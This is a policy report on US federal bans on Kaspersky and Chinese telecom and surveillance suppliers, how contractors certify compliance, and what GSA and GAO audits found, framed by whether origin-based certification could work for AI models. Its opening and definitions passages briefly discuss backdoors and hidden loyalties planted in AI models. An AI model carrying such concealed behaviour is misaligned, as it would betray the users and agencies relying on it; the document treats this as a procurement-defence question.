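# Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky certifications in US federal contracts, and whether they would work for AI models

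## The bans and what contractors must state

United States law bars federal agencies from buying anything made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, or telecommunications and video surveillance equipment made by five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Firms that sell to the government must also state whether they supply or use the Chinese companies' equipment. Do those statements keep distrusted equipment out? And could a similar certificate about a supplier's identity work for AI models? The danger in a model may lie in hidden behaviour, which any developer, foreign or domestic, could have put there.

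### How a federal contract binds the seller

Nearly every purchase by a federal executive agency follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a set of standard rules and contract terms. The FAR Council, which writes it, consists of the White House's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA (Federal Register, 2026). When Congress bans a supplier, the council turns the ban into a numbered text such as 52.204-25. Contracting officers, who buy on the government's behalf, put that text into contracts and the solicitations that invite bids. A company accepts the text by bidding or signing.

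These texts use both prohibitions and representations. A prohibition clause forbids the contractor to supply or use something, and a contractor who breaks it is in breach whether or not it ever made a statement on the subject. A representation is a formal statement of fact that a company makes when it registers or bids, such as that it is a small business or that it uses no Huawei equipment. People ordinarily call such statements certifications, but the council's *FAR Overhaul* text distinguishes the two terms. Sellers "represent" that they use no banned telecommunications equipment but "certify" that they do no restricted business in Sudan. The text lists specific penalties for a false Sudan certification, up to three years' exclusion from federal contracts, and has no matching list for telecommunications.

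Companies register in the System for Award Management (SAM), a government database that held 387,967 vendors in February 2020. They make standing representations there on subjects such as environmental compliance and company size, and renew them every year instead of filling in the same forms with each bid. SAM also lists the companies that agencies may not buy from.

A false statement is at the least a breach of contract, for which an agency can cancel or terminate the contract, the FAR Council wrote in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08* (2020). The False Claims Act provides a stronger remedy, letting the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, sue for three times the government's losses plus penalties. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate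 ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes. So a wrong answer about Huawei equipment is not enough by itself; someone must also show that the company gave it knowingly, in this sense, and that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. The government has prosecuted sellers for false statements about where equipment came from, though nobody routinely checks the statements.

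Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model responds. A backdoor is a behaviour deliberately planted in a product that normally stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. A hidden loyalty is an AI model's concealed disposition to serve the interests of a particular person or group. An origin test accepts or rejects a product based on who made it or where it was made. A behavioural test bases that decision on what the product does when someone examines it.

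The FAR's definition of supply chain risk covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "maliciously introduce unwanted functionality". This would describe a backdoor in an AI model rather well, and it doesn't depend on nationality. The bans on Kaspersky and the Chinese companies are much narrower, because they are based on a product's origin rather than its behaviour.

### Kaspersky: a ban without a statement

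Section 1634 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018, enacted in December 2017, bars the government from using Kaspersky hardware, software or services as of October 1, 2018. To implement the ban, the FAR Council published clause 52.204-23 in the Federal Register's *Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2018). The clause took effect that July.

The clause bans a product if Kaspersky developed or provided it, if it includes anything that Kaspersky developed even in part, or if one of its components uses Kaspersky code. There is no minimum amount, so a single Kaspersky scanning library inside another company's firewall is enough. The ban also covers any successor to Kaspersky, any company that controls Kaspersky or shares an owner with it, and any company in which Kaspersky holds a majority. The codified version, *Subpart 4.20 Prohibition on Contracting for Hardware,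 Software, and Services*, states that the ban applies with or without "Lab" in the company's name.

Contractors may not supply such products to the government or use them to develop data or other deliverables under the contract. Contractors may still use the products on their own office computers for other work.

The Kaspersky clause bans the company's products and requires contractors to report any they find, but it doesn't require them to certify that what they sell is free of Kaspersky code. A contractor that finds a Kaspersky product among its deliveries, or hears of one from a subcontractor or anyone else, has one business day to report the contract number, supplier, brand and model. Within ten business days of that report, it must explain what it had done to keep Kaspersky out, why that failed, and what it will do differently. Contractors must also pass the same terms on to their subcontractors.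 The council guessed that 5 percent of contractors would have something to report, about five times each, for a total of 24,410 reports a year. Because there is no signed certification, a lawyer pursuing a contractor that failed to report must argue that it breached the clause.

The council considered making compliance easier with a public list of products that contain Kaspersky code. In 2018 it asked industry how such a list might work and got no suggestions. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2019), left the clause unchanged. The council dropped the list as impractical because other companies' products keep gaining and losing Kaspersky components. It saw the same problem with a list of companies, since ownership and affiliations also change. The statute's one-line origin test ("nothing from Kaspersky") therefore leaves each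 seller to work out which products it covers.

### Section 889: two bans on five companies

Section 889 of the next year's defense act went further, with two bans known as Part A and Part B. Part A, in force since August 13, 2019, stops agencies from buying equipment, systems or services that use the Chinese companies' equipment. Part B, in force since August 13, 2020, stops agencies from contracting with a company that itself uses such equipment, whatever the contract is for. For example, Part B could stop an agency from hiring a caterer that uses a Huawei router in its head office.

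The Federal Register's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2019) repeats the statute's wording, which covers any telecommunications equipment made by Huawei or ZTE. It covers video and telecommunications equipment made by Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only "for the purpose of public safety, security of Government facilities", the surveillance of critical infrastructure and other national security purposes. It also covers services that these companies provide or that run on their equipment. The Secretary of Defense can add companies that he or she reasonably believes are owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the Chinese government. The wording also covers each named company's subsidiaries (firms it owns more than half of) and affiliates (companies tied to it by ownership or control). SAM lists the ones the government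 knows about.

In 2020 the council justified the bans by arguing that Chinese companies, including the five named ones, have a legal duty to cooperate with China's intelligence services. A contractor using their equipment might therefore depend on something those services could direct in a crisis. The council did not base its case on flaws found in the equipment. Asking who the supplier is makes sense if the concern is who could give that supplier orders. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI models depends on how much of their danger comes from who controls the supplier.

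Both parts ban covered equipment only when it is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or critical technology within it. This condition excludes little. The model text that the Department of Energy (2026) circulated defines such a component as one "necessary for the proper function or performance of a piece of equipment", system or service, which is true of nearly any working part. The council took its definition of "critical technology" from a 2018 law on foreign investment, including the entries for nuclear materials and dangerous toxins. It conceded that the definition was overbroad but argued that this did no harm.

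The statute makes two exceptions. One is for equipment that cannot route or redirect users' data traffic or see into it. The other is for services that connect to someone else's facilities, such as backhaul (the links that join a local network to the core one) and roaming. In 2020 the council read the connection exception as covering only what an agency buys, so a contractor whose own internet provider used covered equipment for backhaul fell under Part B's ban and needed a waiver. The council's September 2025 text lists the same exception under the contractor's own use, so the council appears to have quietly reversed its 2020 reading.

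The head of an agency could grant a contractor one waiver from Part B, to expire no later than August 13, 2022. The contractor had to justify the delay and submit a full account of the covered equipment in its supply chain, along with a plan to phase it out. The agency then had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and notify Congress. The council expected this to take at least a few weeks, and told agencies in a hurry that they could reasonably give the contract to a bidder who needed no waiver. The Director can also grant waivers, and the statute sets no expiry date for them. The Defense Department obtained one on August 12, 2020, a day before Part B took effect, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Latest Developments Under Section 889 Part B*.

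Both parts apply even to the smallest purchases and to products anyone can buy in a shop. The argument is that a risky device is just as risky when it is cheap and popular. Federal grants follow separate rules.

Part B binds a surprisingly narrow set of companies. Part A flows down to every subcontractor, but Part B applies only to the prime contractor, because the statute concerns companies that an agency "enters into a contract" with, and agencies do not contract directly with subcontractors. Part B also covers only the legal entity that signs, even though it counts all affiliates of the named companies. In 2020 the council considered extending the statement to the signer's domestic parents, subsidiaries and affiliates by August 2021, but the September 2025 text still covers only the company making the offer. A corporate group can therefore put its federal business in one subsidiary and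 keep its Hikvision cameras in another.

### Three texts, and a search that need not be an audit

A contractor meets Section 889 three times: when it registers, when it bids, and while it performs the contract.

The general statement in SAM is provision 52.204-26. The council created it for Part A in December 2019, and the Federal Register (2019) presents it as a way to cut paperwork. The council added Part B in the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (2020), effective October 26 of that year. Each year, the company declares that it "does" or "does not" provide covered equipment to the government, and that it "does" or "does not" use covered equipment or anything that uses it. A company that answers "does not" can skip the matching question in its individual bids.

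All other bidders must complete 52.204-24, the statement in the offer, which covers the particular contract. A bidder who reports supplying or using covered equipment must give its manufacturer, brand, model and purpose, and explain why the law might still permit it. The contracting officer uses this information to decide whether an exception applies or a waiver is worth pursuing. Because the officer can choose a competitor instead, a bidder who truthfully answers "does" may lose the contract. If the answer is "does not", the officer may generally rely on it unless there is reason to doubt it, in which case the officer follows up, for example by consulting the agency's lawyers.

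After the award, clause 52.204-25 applies. It contains the prohibition and a duty to report, with the same deadlines as the Kaspersky clause. A contractor that discovers covered equipment or hears of it has one business day to report the basic facts and ten more business days to provide the explanation. The council again assumed that about 5 percent of contractors would file such reports, for both parts of Section 889.

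Before answering for Part B, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry", and the definition of that term probably matters more than anything else in these rules. In July 2020 the council defined it as "an inquiry designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about who made or provided the covered equipment it uses. The council added that the inquiry "need not include an internal or third-party audit", and explained elsewhere in the same notice that it had mainly documents and other records in mind. The company therefore has to search its files, but it doesn't have to inspect its equipment, scan its network or contact its suppliers.

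A contractor can therefore give a false answer without being dishonest. For example, a Hikvision camera may be white-labelled, meaning that it is sold under another company's brand. If the invoice and box name an American reseller and nothing in the contractor's records mentions Hikvision, a reasonable inquiry will not reveal the maker, and the contractor may answer "does not". That answer is false but complies with the rule. It would also be hard to challenge under the False Claims Act, because the contractor neither knew the answer was false nor avoided finding out.

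There is a decent argument for such a light standard. About three quarters of the vendors in SAM are small businesses, and auditing all of them would be very expensive and drive many out of the federal market. The council also knew very little about what contractors could find out. In its 2020 notice, it wrote that data on how much covered equipment is in the world's supply chains is "extremely limited", and it asked companies how much insight they had into their own systems and components. But contractors found the standard unclear. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that advises them, complained that the second 2020 rule did little to clarify what "use" or "reasonable inquiry" meant.

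### One camera in a warehouse

Suppose a firm sells payroll software to a federal agency and also rents out storage space. One of its warehouses, unconnected to its federal work, has a single Hikvision camera at the loading door.

Part A is simple because the agency is buying software that neither comes with a camera nor runs on one. The firm answers "does not provide" in SAM and skips the question in its bid.

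Under Part B, it doesn't matter that the warehouse has no federal role, because the council stated in 2020 that use counts whether or not it occurs in work under a federal contract. The firm might argue that the condition attached to Hikvision isn't met, because a camera on a private loading door serves no "public safety" or national security purpose. That reading is reasonable, but it is risky to base a formal statement on it, since many people would call deterring burglars a matter of public safety.

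If the camera is covered, the firm has to answer "does". The annual question applies to any use of covered equipment, with no "substantial or essential" threshold, so it makes no difference that this is one camera in a company of hundreds. In each bid the firm must then answer again, name the brand and model, and explain why the contract should go ahead anyway. The component test does not help, because the camera is clearly essential to a one-camera system. The exception for equipment that gives no visibility into user data is also hard to invoke, since a networked camera handles the footage it records. Agency heads can no longer grant waivers from Part B. In practice the firm replaces the camera with another brand and answers "does not".

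The firm could miss the camera if it carried a reseller's label and a facilities manager had bought it years ago from a local installer whose invoice listed only "security camera, 1". The firm would search its records properly, find no mention of Hikvision, and answer "does not". The SAM list would not help, because it covers companies and not the products that other firms sell under their own labels. If the landlord had installed the camera, it would also be unclear who "uses" it, and the council asked for comments on landlords. If an electrician recognised the camera after the award, the firm would have one business day to report it.

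Here, Part B works well against a camera visibly branded as Hikvision, but hardly at all against a Hikvision camera with another name on it. It also requires some effort from the firm over a device that could never have touched the agency's payroll data. The council would reply, with some justification, that it also wants to protect contractors' own systems from espionage and disruption, and that it cannot know in advance which of those systems will matter.

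### What the council thought it would cost

According to the July 2020 notice, the Part B rule would cost contractors at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year.

Around $11 billion of the first-year figure is the cost of filling in the statement in each offer. The council multiplied three hours per statement by $94.76 an hour, 102,792 contractors and 378 statements per contractor. The three hours came from "subject matter expert judgment". A year earlier, the council had assumed an average of 0.105 hours, or about six minutes, for the very similar Part A statement. With six minutes instead of three hours, the Part B formula gives less than $400 million. The estimated drop in later years is equally doubtful, because the council counted only newly registered companies, as if existing contractors would stop bidding.

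The $12 billion estimate mostly covers the cost of making the statement, not the work needed to make it true. The council left out the cost of a reasonable inquiry and the cost of removing and replacing equipment because it had no reliable data on either. It acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" and expected the total to rise as information came in.

Six weeks later, the annual statement in SAM lowered the estimate. The council put the net saving for contractors at $1.6 billion in the first year (though its own figures, $2.2 billion less $331 million, give about $1.9 billion) and roughly $1 billion a year after that. In July the council had assumed that an official would spend three hours reviewing each statement in an offer, which would cost the government another $11 billion. In August it allowed five minutes to review an annual statement, which is enough time to read an answer but far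 too little to test it.

### The rewritten rules

In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole FAR for the first time since the 1980s, under an executive order meant to simplify federal buying. The work has two phases, which the law firm Wiley tracks in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. In the first, the council posted new text part by part, and agencies adopted it through temporary departures from the official rules. That phase is over, and many agencies already issue contracts on the new terms. The second phase turns the text into permanent regulation.

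The supplier bans are now in Part 40, which the council created in 2024 with no rules in it, according to the Federal Register. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists the older provisions that its adopted version replaces. The numbers for the rules discussed above are as follows.

| Subject | Older text | September 2025 text | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on supplying and using covered equipment | 52.204-24 and 52.204-26 | 52.240-90 | 52.240-2 |
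| Section 889 prohibition and reports | 52.204-25 | 52.240-91 | 52.240-3 |
| Kaspersky prohibition and reports | 52.204-23 | 52.240-91 | 52.240-3 |

The biggest change is that companies no longer check boxes to make their statement. Under the new provision, a company that submits an offer without attaching a disclosure represents that it will not provide covered equipment and does not use any. In the version that the Department of Energy circulated, both parts of the statement are now based on a reasonable inquiry, so the company answers only for what its records show. The older Part A statement, which covered what the company would provide, did not have this qualification. The new text still doesn't require an internal or external audit. Kaspersky products are still banned, but contractors still don't have to make a statement about them.

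A company that signs without disclosing anything makes a legal representation, just as it would by ticking a box. In practice, though, this may be weaker. Having to tick "does" or "does not" makes someone in the company stop and choose, and the annual answers in SAM left a record for each company that an auditor could search. Under the new text, only disclosures leave a record. However, hardly anyone was reading the old answers, and a company determined to ignore the question could do so under either system.

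The council proposed the permanent version on June 23, 2026, and took comments until July 23. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) picks out the differences. Disclosures and reports would all run on a single 72-hour clock in place of the one-business-day rule. "Critical technology" would lose its toxins and come to mean technology without which a system cannot adequately function. Selling, maintaining or testing covered equipment, or doing warranty work on it, would not by itself count as "using" it, and neither would an employee's own phone. (The warehouse camera stays on the wrong side of that line.)

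One proposed definition addresses white-labelling. Equipment would count as "produced" by a named company if that company manufactured, designed or developed it, or licensed the intellectual property in it. A rebadged Hikvision camera would then be a Hikvision product, and so would a camera that another factory builds to Hikvision's design. The definition would settle whether the law covers these cameras, but it would not help a buyer find out who designed one.

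The old and new systems overlap for now. In June 2026, Wiley still described separate statements in SAM as current practice. The firm's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) records a second batch of proposed rules on September 18, and the firm expects the last before the end of the year.

### Exclusion orders and chips

A weakness of both Section 889 and the Kaspersky ban is that naming a new company takes an act of Congress or, for Chinese telecommunications and surveillance firms, a finding by the Secretary of Defense. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is more general. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence each order the agencies in their charge to exclude a named supplier or product, or to remove it from their systems. The orders can cover any information technology, including software and cloud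 services, which on its face includes AI models. Much as under Part B, contractors search SAM for orders, make a reasonable inquiry and represent that they will neither supply nor use what an order prohibits. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Interim Rule Outlining Procedures Relating to Excluded Covered Articles* (2023) explicitly compares the two processes. Contractors must also report anything they find later, and the 2026 proposal would have prime contractors check SAM for new orders every quarter. A separate proposal would let a single agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases, and Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* warns contractors not to confuse the two.

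The next ban covers semiconductors. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023 bars agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese makers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The FAR Council has proposed a rule to carry it out. This law also has a Part B, but a narrower one that covers only the electronic products an agency is buying and the parts they use, not the chips in the contractor's own offices and warehouses. The statute lets contractors rely on their suppliers' certificates and, again, does not require them to commission an independent audit. Chips are harder to trace than cameras because they are made several suppliers down the chain and often carry no name that the final seller would recognise, so each company's certificate will rest on one from its own supplier.

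## Audits of contractors' statements

A contracting officer may normally accept as true a contractor's statement that it "does not" supply banned products. *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items* (2023), an audit by the General Services Administration (GSA) Office of Inspector General, is the closest examination so far of how reliable such statements are. The auditors found banned products on sale from companies that had declared they supplied none. They could not establish how often this happens, and later federal audits haven't done so either.

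### How GSA searched its catalogue

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that other agencies use to order at pre-agreed prices. It covers nearly 64 million commercial products and services, and agencies spent about $7 billion through it on telecommunications items between October 2018 and February 2022. Each contractor publishes a price list, and once a GSA contracting officer approves it, its contents go into an online shop, GSA Advantage.

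The officer should catch banned products at that point. But GSA's staff relied on contractors' statements in SAM, and a senior compliance official told the auditors that the contractor alone was responsible for compliance.

GSA had its own check, called the Prohibited Products Robomod. About once a quarter, software searched the online shop for keywords, including the banned companies' names, and specialists reviewed the items it flagged. If they judged an item to be banned, GSA hid it from shoppers and amended the contract to remove it. The contractor then had 30 days to delete the item from its own price list. This deletion matters because agencies can also buy from the price list without going through the shop.

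GSA ran nine rounds of this search between November 2018 and February 2022. The software flagged 2,787 items on 131 contracts, and the specialists judged that 32 of them, on 23 contracts, were banned. Some of the others were accessories that work only with a banned company's product, such as a plug-in module for a Huawei switch. The law allows these, but GSA tries to remove them too.

The 32 items found in a catalogue of 64 million are a minimum, because a keyword search checks only what the seller typed. It will find a camera whose listing mentions Hikvision but miss the same camera under a reseller's brand. The low count therefore doesn't establish that hardly any banned equipment was on sale, and the 32 items probably came mostly from sellers who weren't trying to hide anything.

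### Were all 23 statements false?

All 23 contractors had stated in SAM that they neither supplied nor used banned equipment. GSA Office of Inspector General auditors concluded that GSA should not rely on these statements alone. That conclusion is sound, but the figure of 23 is weaker evidence than it seems, because finding banned products on 23 contracts does not prove that all 23 statements were false.

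GSA searched for products covered by either ban, but the statement in SAM covers only Section 889. A reseller with Kaspersky antivirus software on its price list could therefore truthfully answer "does not provide" in SAM while breaking the Kaspersky clause.

The auditors wrote that the 32 items included computer monitors and antivirus software, but they did not count how many fell under each ban. They described four contracts in detail. One contractor listed 21 antivirus products and another listed nine. A third sold software licences from a banned company that the auditors did not name. Only the fourth, which listed three modems, looks like a plain contradiction of the SAM statement. (The contractor with nine antivirus products had also offered a Dahua video decoder in the online shop, so its statement may have been false as well.)

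The searches also began nine months before Part A took effect and more than a year before the SAM statement existed, so a contractor could have dropped a product that GSA found in an early round and then answered truthfully. The audit doesn't give dates for the statements. The number of false ones is between one and 23, and probably more than one, because Kaspersky doesn't make computer monitors.

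A false statement can also be an honest mistake. All four contractors were resellers, three of them selling goods from various manufacturers, and such a company may not know who made everything in its catalogue. That explanation is less plausible once GSA has amended the contract to remove a particular product. The contractor with the software licences repeatedly uploaded a banned item between August 2020 and September 2021, after GSA's search had already found it.

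The auditors also tested only half of what the contractors had stated. They checked the statement about supplying covered equipment against price lists, but did not visit offices to see what equipment the contractors were using. The audit therefore contains no evidence on whether the contractors' Part B statements were true.

### Items that stayed on sale or came back

To see whether GSA's removals worked, the auditors examined all 23 contracts on which GSA had found banned items and 11 others that looked suspicious. Of the 11, three belonged to affiliates of the named companies, three sold products from a Dahua subsidiary that had appeared in a news article, and five turned up in the auditors' own search of the online shop. Four of the 34 contracts, or 12 percent, still had banned items on their price lists.

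The auditors picked contracts where they expected trouble and warned that the results could not be projected to the rest, so the 12 percent figure is not an estimate of how many contractors sell banned equipment. The 34 contracts made up about 3 percent of telecommunications sales under the programme. The sample does show that a product could stay on a government price list long after GSA had identified it as banned.

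GSA amended the contract covering the 21 antivirus products three times, in December 2020, April 2021 and September 2021, but the products stayed on the price list until March 2, 2023. Another contractor took 140 days to remove an item instead of the permitted 30. In another case, GSA itself was slow: it hid an item from the online shop in February 2022 but took more than three months to amend the contract. GSA had no procedure for checking that contractors did what the amendments required.

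Of the 32 banned items, 10 had been removed from the shop but were back on sale under slightly different part numbers. GSA's system gives each listing an identification number and keeps a list of the numbers it has blocked. If a seller changes the part number, the manufacturer's name or the unit of sale, the system treats the listing as a new product and issues a new identification number, which isn't on the blocked list. For example, GSA had blocked a product with the part number USG110, and the auditors found a listing for ICAS1YUSG110C. In nine of the ten cases, the new part number contains the whole old one, so a search for part numbers containing the old ones would have found them.

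The official who ran the search told the auditors it was unclear whether anyone had changed the numbers on purpose. The same official first agreed that the relisted products were banned, but later said that only two of the ten still contained banned software. Even if that is right, the search did poorly, because GSA learned of all ten from its auditors. The underlying data have not improved much since. In 2026 the inspector general reported that GSA had no effective process for keeping product data accurate in its pricing systems, and made six recommendations about mismatched manufacturers and part numbers (Jamison 2026, *GSA OIG Flags FAS Product Data Gaps in Pricing System*).

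The auditors also ran GSA's search terms for the five Chinese companies and found two items that GSA had missed, the Dahua decoder and a ZTE adapter. Both listings named the manufacturer. An official eventually said that one of them was banned.

GSA knew of at least one agency that had bought banned products, but it did not track such purchases or tell the buyers. The auditors thought other agencies had probably bought them too and might still be using them without knowing. The head of the GSA service that runs the programme agreed to all five of the auditors' recommendations, which included faster removal of banned products, tougher consequences for repeat offenders, and refunds for agencies that had bought the products.

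### Spending and statements in the 2026 audit

Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how GSA and the Defense Department were applying Section 889, and its findings were more favourable. According to GAO's *Telecommunications*, published on September 22, 2026, agencies reduced their spending with the five named companies after the ban took effect in fiscal year 2019. In three of the fiscal years up to 2025, agencies spent nothing with those companies. Some of the spending in the other years may have been lawful, because the statute allowed waivers for a time.

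This is good evidence that agencies stopped signing contracts with Huawei and the others, but very weak evidence that they stopped buying the companies' equipment, because spending records name the company that the agency pays. If an agency buys a Dahua camera from an American reseller, the money counts as spending with the reseller. All four contractors that still listed banned items in the 2023 audit were resellers, so those items could all have stayed on sale even if direct spending with the named companies had fallen to zero.

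GAO also found that nearly 90 percent of companies with active federal contracts in fiscal year 2025 had publicly stated in SAM, as of March 2026, that they did not use equipment from the named companies. The rest do not necessarily use it, since a company may have given no public answer.

This figure is a nearly circular measure of compliance, because it counts the companies whose answer keeps them eligible for contracts. A company that never checked would give the same answer as one that had searched every building. The 23 contractors in the earlier audit would all have counted as compliant. The figure does show that the process reaches most contractors, which wasn't guaranteed when the Part B rule took effect.

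*The Compliance System That Runs on Trust* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the audit, adds that contracting officers at GSA and the Defense Department do not "regularly check the accuracy of representations". The rules don't require them to. The inspector general had found much the same at GSA three years earlier.

Both agencies have built tools that make the statements easier to look up. GSA's *Section 889 Tools* describes a search page that GSA developed with NASA and an automated Defense Department service that answers requests about a vendor. The tools are mainly for purchase cardholders, the employees who buy small items with a government charge card and have no contracting officer to check the vendor for them. Both tools return the vendor's own answer without checking whether it is true.

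The tools may also stop working, because they depend on the annual answers in SAM, which the rewritten federal rules replace with a statement in each offer. Bureaucracy Times reports that GSA and Defense Department officials told the auditors they were worried that cardholders would no longer be able to look up a vendor's current status, and that neither agency had worked out what to do about it. Auditors would also be unable to repeat the 90 percent count if only companies with something to disclose leave a record.

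### The agencies' case

The agencies have a reasonable defence for not verifying every contractor's answers. Congress placed the duty to comply with the ban on the contractor, which knows far more about its own stock and offices than a contracting officer does. To verify them all, an officer would need the power to inspect private premises and the technical skill to identify a camera's maker, and would have little time left for purchasing. GAO accepted that both agencies have processes that help keep them from buying banned equipment, including GSA's automated removals from its catalogue.

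As a second check, the catalogue search also found banned products that contractors' statements had not revealed, and hid them from the online shop before some of the slower paperwork began. Contractors sometimes report the problems they find. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter, told the Defense Department in 2023 and again in 2024 that it had found prohibited Chinese magnets in the aircraft's supply chain. Those magnets fall under a different law, which also relies on the contractor.

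I would be wrong to call this system useless on the evidence of 32 items.

This defence covers only honest, well-informed contractors, and the harder cases are contractors who don't know what they have or would rather not find out. Lockheed's reports were also expensive. A Defense Department official said in GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) that each discovery of magnets stopped production for six months, and that payments to the contractor stopped too. A smaller supplier that saw this might well decide not to check its own products very carefully.

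### Who counts as an affiliate

The ban extends to the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, so contractors and officials need to know which companies those are. Part A took effect in August 2019, but GSA did not start looking for affiliates' products in its catalogue until February 2022. One subsidiary of a named company made about $87,000 in sales through a GSA contract in fiscal year 2020, and GSA did not cancel that contract until March 2022. In the 2023 audit, GSA Office of Inspector General auditors put the number of known affiliates and subsidiaries at more than 400.

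GSA's list has since grown to about 700 companies, according to Bureaucracy Times. The Defense Department keeps no list, and its officials told the auditors that corporate structures change too quickly for one to stay useful. This concern has some merit. Officials also told GAO for a May 2026 report that no authoritative list of affiliates exists and that any list is accurate only when it is made. But an agency using an outdated list of 700 companies would still catch more than one using a list of five, and it could update the list.

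SAM is supposed to show the affiliates the government knows about. But Bureaucracy Times reports that GSA had never given its own list to other agencies and had exchanged information with the Defense Department only occasionally until the auditors started asking questions. Both agencies pointed out that the statute does not require them to share.

GAO's *Telecommunications* makes four recommendations to GSA and the Defense Department, all about sharing information with other agencies. Two are to share information about affiliates periodically, using the federal cybersecurity agency's existing channels where appropriate. The other two are to share what they have learned from applying Section 889, so that other agencies can use it for this ban and future ones. Both agencies agreed. According to Bureaucracy Times, GSA said it was working on a plan, and the Defense Department said it would assess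 whether collecting the information was feasible. All four recommendations were still open in late November 2026.

None of the four calls for checking whether contractors' statements are true. Better lists would help GSA's keyword search and contractors that want to answer correctly, but they would not help with a camera that has no maker's name on it.

### Software that maps suppliers

GSA built its list with commercial "supply chain illumination" tools, which are meant to identify companies' owners and suppliers. They use sources such as company filings, press releases and bills of lading (lists of what a ship or lorry is carrying). In principle, such a tool could check a contractor's statement without relying on the contractor.

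GAO reported that the Air Force assessed three of these tools in 2024 and found their maps 60 to 70 percent accurate. The tools flagged risks that did not exist and missed some suppliers. An official in one weapons programme found one tool's results unreliable because they contained so many unverified links.

An error rate like that can produce mostly false alarms when few of the companies are a problem. Suppose that a tool examines 10,000 suppliers, of which 100 are affiliates of a named company, and that it is right 65 percent of the time about both groups. It will flag 65 of the affiliates and miss 35. It will also flag 3,465 suppliers that aren't affiliates, so fewer than two flags in a hundred will be correct. The Air Force's figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so the real ratio could be better or worse. Tracing ownership may also be easier than tracing parts, since some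 Defense Department officials said the tools had helped them follow changes in who owned a supplier. The tools seem useful as a source of leads for a human investigator, but an agency could hardly reject a bidder because of a flag alone.

The government's own records don't reliably show where components come from either. The main federal procurement database gives one country of origin for each purchase and omits the origins of its components. It lists the United States as the origin for 114 of 115 active F-35 contracts between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, a period when Lockheed found Chinese magnets in the aircraft. After five years of trying to map the F-35's suppliers in more detail, the Defense Department has origin data for the first two tiers of suppliers on 30,000 of the aircraft's 40,000 parts, but officials estimated that this covers less than 10 percent of all the companies that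 provide components and raw materials for those parts.

Asking suppliers directly hasn't worked well either. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's general supplies, asked 63 suppliers for information about their own sources. Thirty-seven agreed to help, and five had given complete answers. Those that refused said that answering would take extra work and could expose trade secrets, and that no contract required it. GAO recommended that the Defense Department test contract terms requiring the information, and the department agreed. Officials and industry representatives warned that some suppliers might still not disclose foreign parts, because doing so could halt production.

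While visiting Lockheed's F-35 factory, Defense Department staff noticed, without the help of software, that robotic arms on the assembly line came from a German manufacturer that a Chinese company now owned.

### Checking an answer against a separate record

The government can check contractors' statements in bulk when it has its own record of the facts. GSA and the Department of Homeland Security compared contractors' entries in SAM with records from E-Verify, the federal system for confirming that employees may legally work in the United States. They found apparent gaps and wrote to 1,579 contractors in November 2026, according to Executive Gov's *GSA, DHS Ask Over 1,500 Firms to Prove E-Verify Compliance*. Some of the gaps may be mismatched identification numbers, and the companies have until December 16 to respond. The comparison required no factory visits, and a company could not pass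 it just by stating that it complied.

No such record exists for the cameras and routers in contractors' buildings. Customs data come closest, and GAO reports that GSA plans to use them more to identify where goods come from. They could show that a product sold as American was declared as Chinese by its importer. However, Section 889 bans particular companies rather than China as a whole. A white-labelled Hikvision camera has the same country of origin as many lawful products, so its customs entry may not reveal that Hikvision made it.

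Inspectors could get around the lack of records by visiting a random sample of 400 contractors that had answered "does not" and identifying the equipment in use. This would let them estimate the share of false answers to within about five percentage points, and it would be far cheaper than making every contractor commission an audit, which the FAR Council declined to do. The inspections would also provide the first real evidence about Part B. Inspectors would need a reliable way to identify a device's manufacturer when it isn't on the label.

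## Searches of government networks and buildings

Federal agencies don't seem to have inspected contractors' premises in this way, but they have searched their own networks and buildings. The fullest account is GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026), which covers the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. GAO picked these six because each contains part of the US intelligence community. In late 2025, the six departments found a total of four suspect devices on their networks, one of which may be a false alarm. They probably missed others because of how they searched.

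These searches help to test Part A, the ban on what agencies buy, but not Part B, which concerns contractors' own equipment.

### Four ways to look for a device

All six departments searched their hardware inventories, which are lists of the equipment they own. Federal security standards require an inventory to give each item's manufacturer, model and location, so a search can be as simple as filtering a column for "Hikvision". The search will find only equipment that has been entered correctly. The White House budget office tells civilian agencies to build their inventories through a Homeland Security programme whose tools collect details of the devices on a network and send them to a dashboard. Agencies must report at least 90 percent of government-issued equipment this way, so an agency can meet the target while missing one device in ten. In GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further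 Guidance and Actions* (2025), officials from seven of 23 agencies said poor data quality was causing problems with their reports, including errors staff had to correct by hand.

All six departments also scanned their networks, using software that detects active devices and tries to identify each one. The software often uses a device's hardware address, part of which is normally a code registered to a manufacturer. Scans can find devices missing from the inventory, but they cannot detect a camera that isn't connected, and they may miss classified networks and phones that connect only occasionally. Most of the departments told GAO that their scans covered between 76 and 100 percent of their network equipment.

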